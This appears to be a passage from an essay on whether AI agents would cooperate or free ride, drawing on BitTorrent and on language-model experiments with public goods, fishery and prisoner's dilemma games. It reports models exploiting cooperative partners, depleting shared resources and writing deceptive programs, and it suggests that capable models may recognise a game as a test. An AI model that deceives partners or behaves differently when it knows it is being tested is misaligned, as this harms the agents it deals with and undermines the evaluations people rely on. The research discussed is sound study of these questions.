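The effort that put people off wouldn't deter an AI agent that can write software. It could modify its own client, try different settings on thousands of jobs and keep whatever worked best. It could also measure whether sharing less had helped, which would reduce the uncertainty that Ganga thought might deter lazy free riders.

Vinkó and Hales (2015), in *Towards the Coevolution of Incentives in BitTorrent*, simulated peers that changed clients in this way. They tested every pair of 540 BitTorrent client variants in a swarm of 50 peers, with half the peers starting on each variant. Over 500 rounds, peers could switch to the other variant. Under one rule, a peer compared its download speed with that of a randomly chosen peer and copied that peer's client if the other peer was downloading faster.

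Sharing mostly beat free riding under this rule and two others that favoured the better-performing variant. When each peer instead looked only at its own past and switched clients only if its speed had fallen, the outcomes were close to random, and free riders generally did about as well as peers that shared. Vinkó and Hales note that this method may be closer to how people choose, since most users see only their own download speed.

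Agents could easily use the first method, because a company that runs 1,000 agents can compare their results. In this simulation, such comparisons favoured sharing. But every variant either split its upload equally among its chosen partners or gave them nothing. None could search for the smallest upload that a partner would accept, as BitTyrant did. Agents that copied what worked might therefore abandon crude free riding but still learn to give as little as their partners would accept.

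Agents can also leave a partner and start again with a stranger more easily than most people can. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) studies anonymous players who can do this as often as they like. In one example, two players earn 8 points each if both cooperate fully, 2 each if both cooperate cautiously and 1 each if both cheat. A player who cheats earns 17 points against a full cooperator and 11 against a cautious one.

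If strangers cooperate fully from the start, a player who cheats and leaves every time gets 17 points per round. Now suppose that every new pair has to spend one round cheating each other and one round cooperating cautiously before it cooperates fully. A player who then cheats in round *n* and starts again with someone new averages:

```
n = 2:           (1 + 11) / 2 = 6
n = 3 or later:  (1 + 2 + 8(n − 3) + 17) / n = 8 − 4/n
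```

The average is always below the 8 that a patient player gets in the long run by staying. The poor opening rounds work like the dues that Friedman and Resnick proposed for newcomers, but nobody has to keep a record of names. These rounds would not deter an agent that expects to need only two or three jobs.

The other explanations apply to AI agents in some cases but not others. Selection among swarms could have a parallel in agent marketplaces, with customers leaving those full of cheats. But customers would have to notice bad work, and a bad translation is much harder to spot than a stalled download. Generosity is also less likely where an owner pays for the computing time each job uses. A home user's spare upload capacity often cost nothing extra, and agents that already hold a collection of web pages could similarly share it at little extra cost.

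Defaults may matter as much for agents as they did for BitTorrent clients. Most owners don't train their own model, so a few developers decide how large numbers of agents behave unless told otherwise. But an owner can change an agent's goals with one sentence of instructions, which is much easier than rewriting a BitTorrent client.

### Public goods and shared fish stocks

Experiments with language models give some idea of those defaults. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play a public goods game. Each player started with 100 points and could keep them or put them all into a shared pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. In a group of four, a player who contributes gets back only 50 points from their own contribution, but everyone ends with 200 if all contribute and with 100 if nobody does.

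OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, contributed 20% of the time. The two models differ in more than reasoning, but prompting GPT-4o to think in five or six steps cut its contributions by nearly half. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

One possible reason is that o1 understood the game better. A player who meets the others only once always earns more by keeping the points, and a model that works through the payoffs will find this. But that can't be the whole explanation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) used a repeated public goods game in which agents could join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another. The o1 models still had trouble cooperating, while some models without built-in reasoning kept contributions high.

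More capable models did better in an earlier experiment on shared resources, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024). Five agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they discussed their plans and caught what they wanted, and then the remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tons. If each agent took 10 tons, the remaining 50 would double and refill the lake, but if each took 15, the remaining 25 would recover only to 50.

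Most models emptied the lake, or used up the shared resource in two similar games, before the 12 months were up. Only the most capable models sometimes avoided this, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents lasted longer when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

In the fishery, overfishing hurts the agent who does it within a month or two, so an agent that can think ahead has a selfish reason to hold back. There is no such reason in a one-shot public goods game. Better reasoning may therefore help cooperation when agents will interact again and hurt it when they won't, though o1's failures in the repeated game suggest that repeated interaction isn't always enough.

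### Repeated games and readable code

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues tested several models in ten-round games. GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, but when its partner cheated once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player might make mistakes.

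This habit would be harmful in a real network, where a failed connection can make a partner miss a deadline. BitTorrent's rule uses only the last 20 seconds of behavior, so the penalty for a lapse ends much sooner.

Models from different companies also played differently. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and varied the chance that each game would end after the current round. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against opponents that cheated. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents took advantage of them. Anthropic's models were the most willing to resume cooperation after it had broken down.

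Software agents could have an option that people lack, which is to let a partner read their code before they deal with each other. Suppose each of two players submits a program that says:

```
if the other program is identical to this one: serve
otherwise: ignore the request
```

If both players submit it, both serve. With the file-sharing payoffs from the start, each gets 6, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 0. Cooperation is then stable even if the two never meet again. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games of this kind in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. Some programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive.

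In an open network, a partner would also need proof that the published program was the one running. BitTorrent clients had no such proof. And most of what an AI agent does depends on a model whose behaviour nobody can predict by reading its code.

All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more capable, so the percentages are a poor guide to what agents would do today.

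Tests of whether a model cheats on its tasks wouldn't establish how it treats other agents. An agent that cheats on a task fails whoever set it, whereas a stranger's translation agent may serve its owner faithfully by overcharging the importer. A model that rarely cheats on tasks might therefore still bargain ruthlessly if its owner told it to.

### Why simple games may mislead

Some researchers on cooperation between AI systems doubt that we can learn much about advanced agents from games like the prisoner's dilemma. The games are far simpler than real dealings, but in a more realistic setting it is hard to tell whether an agent failed to cooperate or just misunderstood the situation. Small changes in wording can also alter a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. And because the games are famous, they probably appear in models' training data, so a model may repeat a textbook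 answer that it wouldn't apply in a less familiar setting, such as a contract negotiation.

A model can also cooperate because it hasn't worked out the payoffs, and it may stop once it does. GPT-4o's 96% contribution rate may reflect this kind of misunderstanding, which would fit the drop that Li and Shirado saw when they prompted the same model to reason. More capable models are less likely to misunderstand a simple game, but they may be more likely to recognise it as a test.

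The researchers who raise these objections propose studying particular properties of agents instead. For the importer's agent, useful ones might include whether it keeps a promise that has become expensive, how well it judges a stranger's honesty, how much it values future business and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would test how a property changes the outcome when agents interact, as the fishery experiment did by prompting agents to imagine everyone acting alike. They would also measure how strongly a given agent has that property, using many different tasks so that the result doesn't depend on one wording.

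A similar approach worked for BitTorrent, where Piatek and colleagues could predict much of a swarm's behaviour from a few properties of its clients, such as how many upload slots they opened and how they divided bandwidth. They could read those properties in the source code, whereas researchers have to infer an AI agent's properties from what it does. An owner's instructions may also change those properties, and a list of them could leave out one that matters. Simulated markets would still be useful for checking whether agents with known properties behave together as expected.
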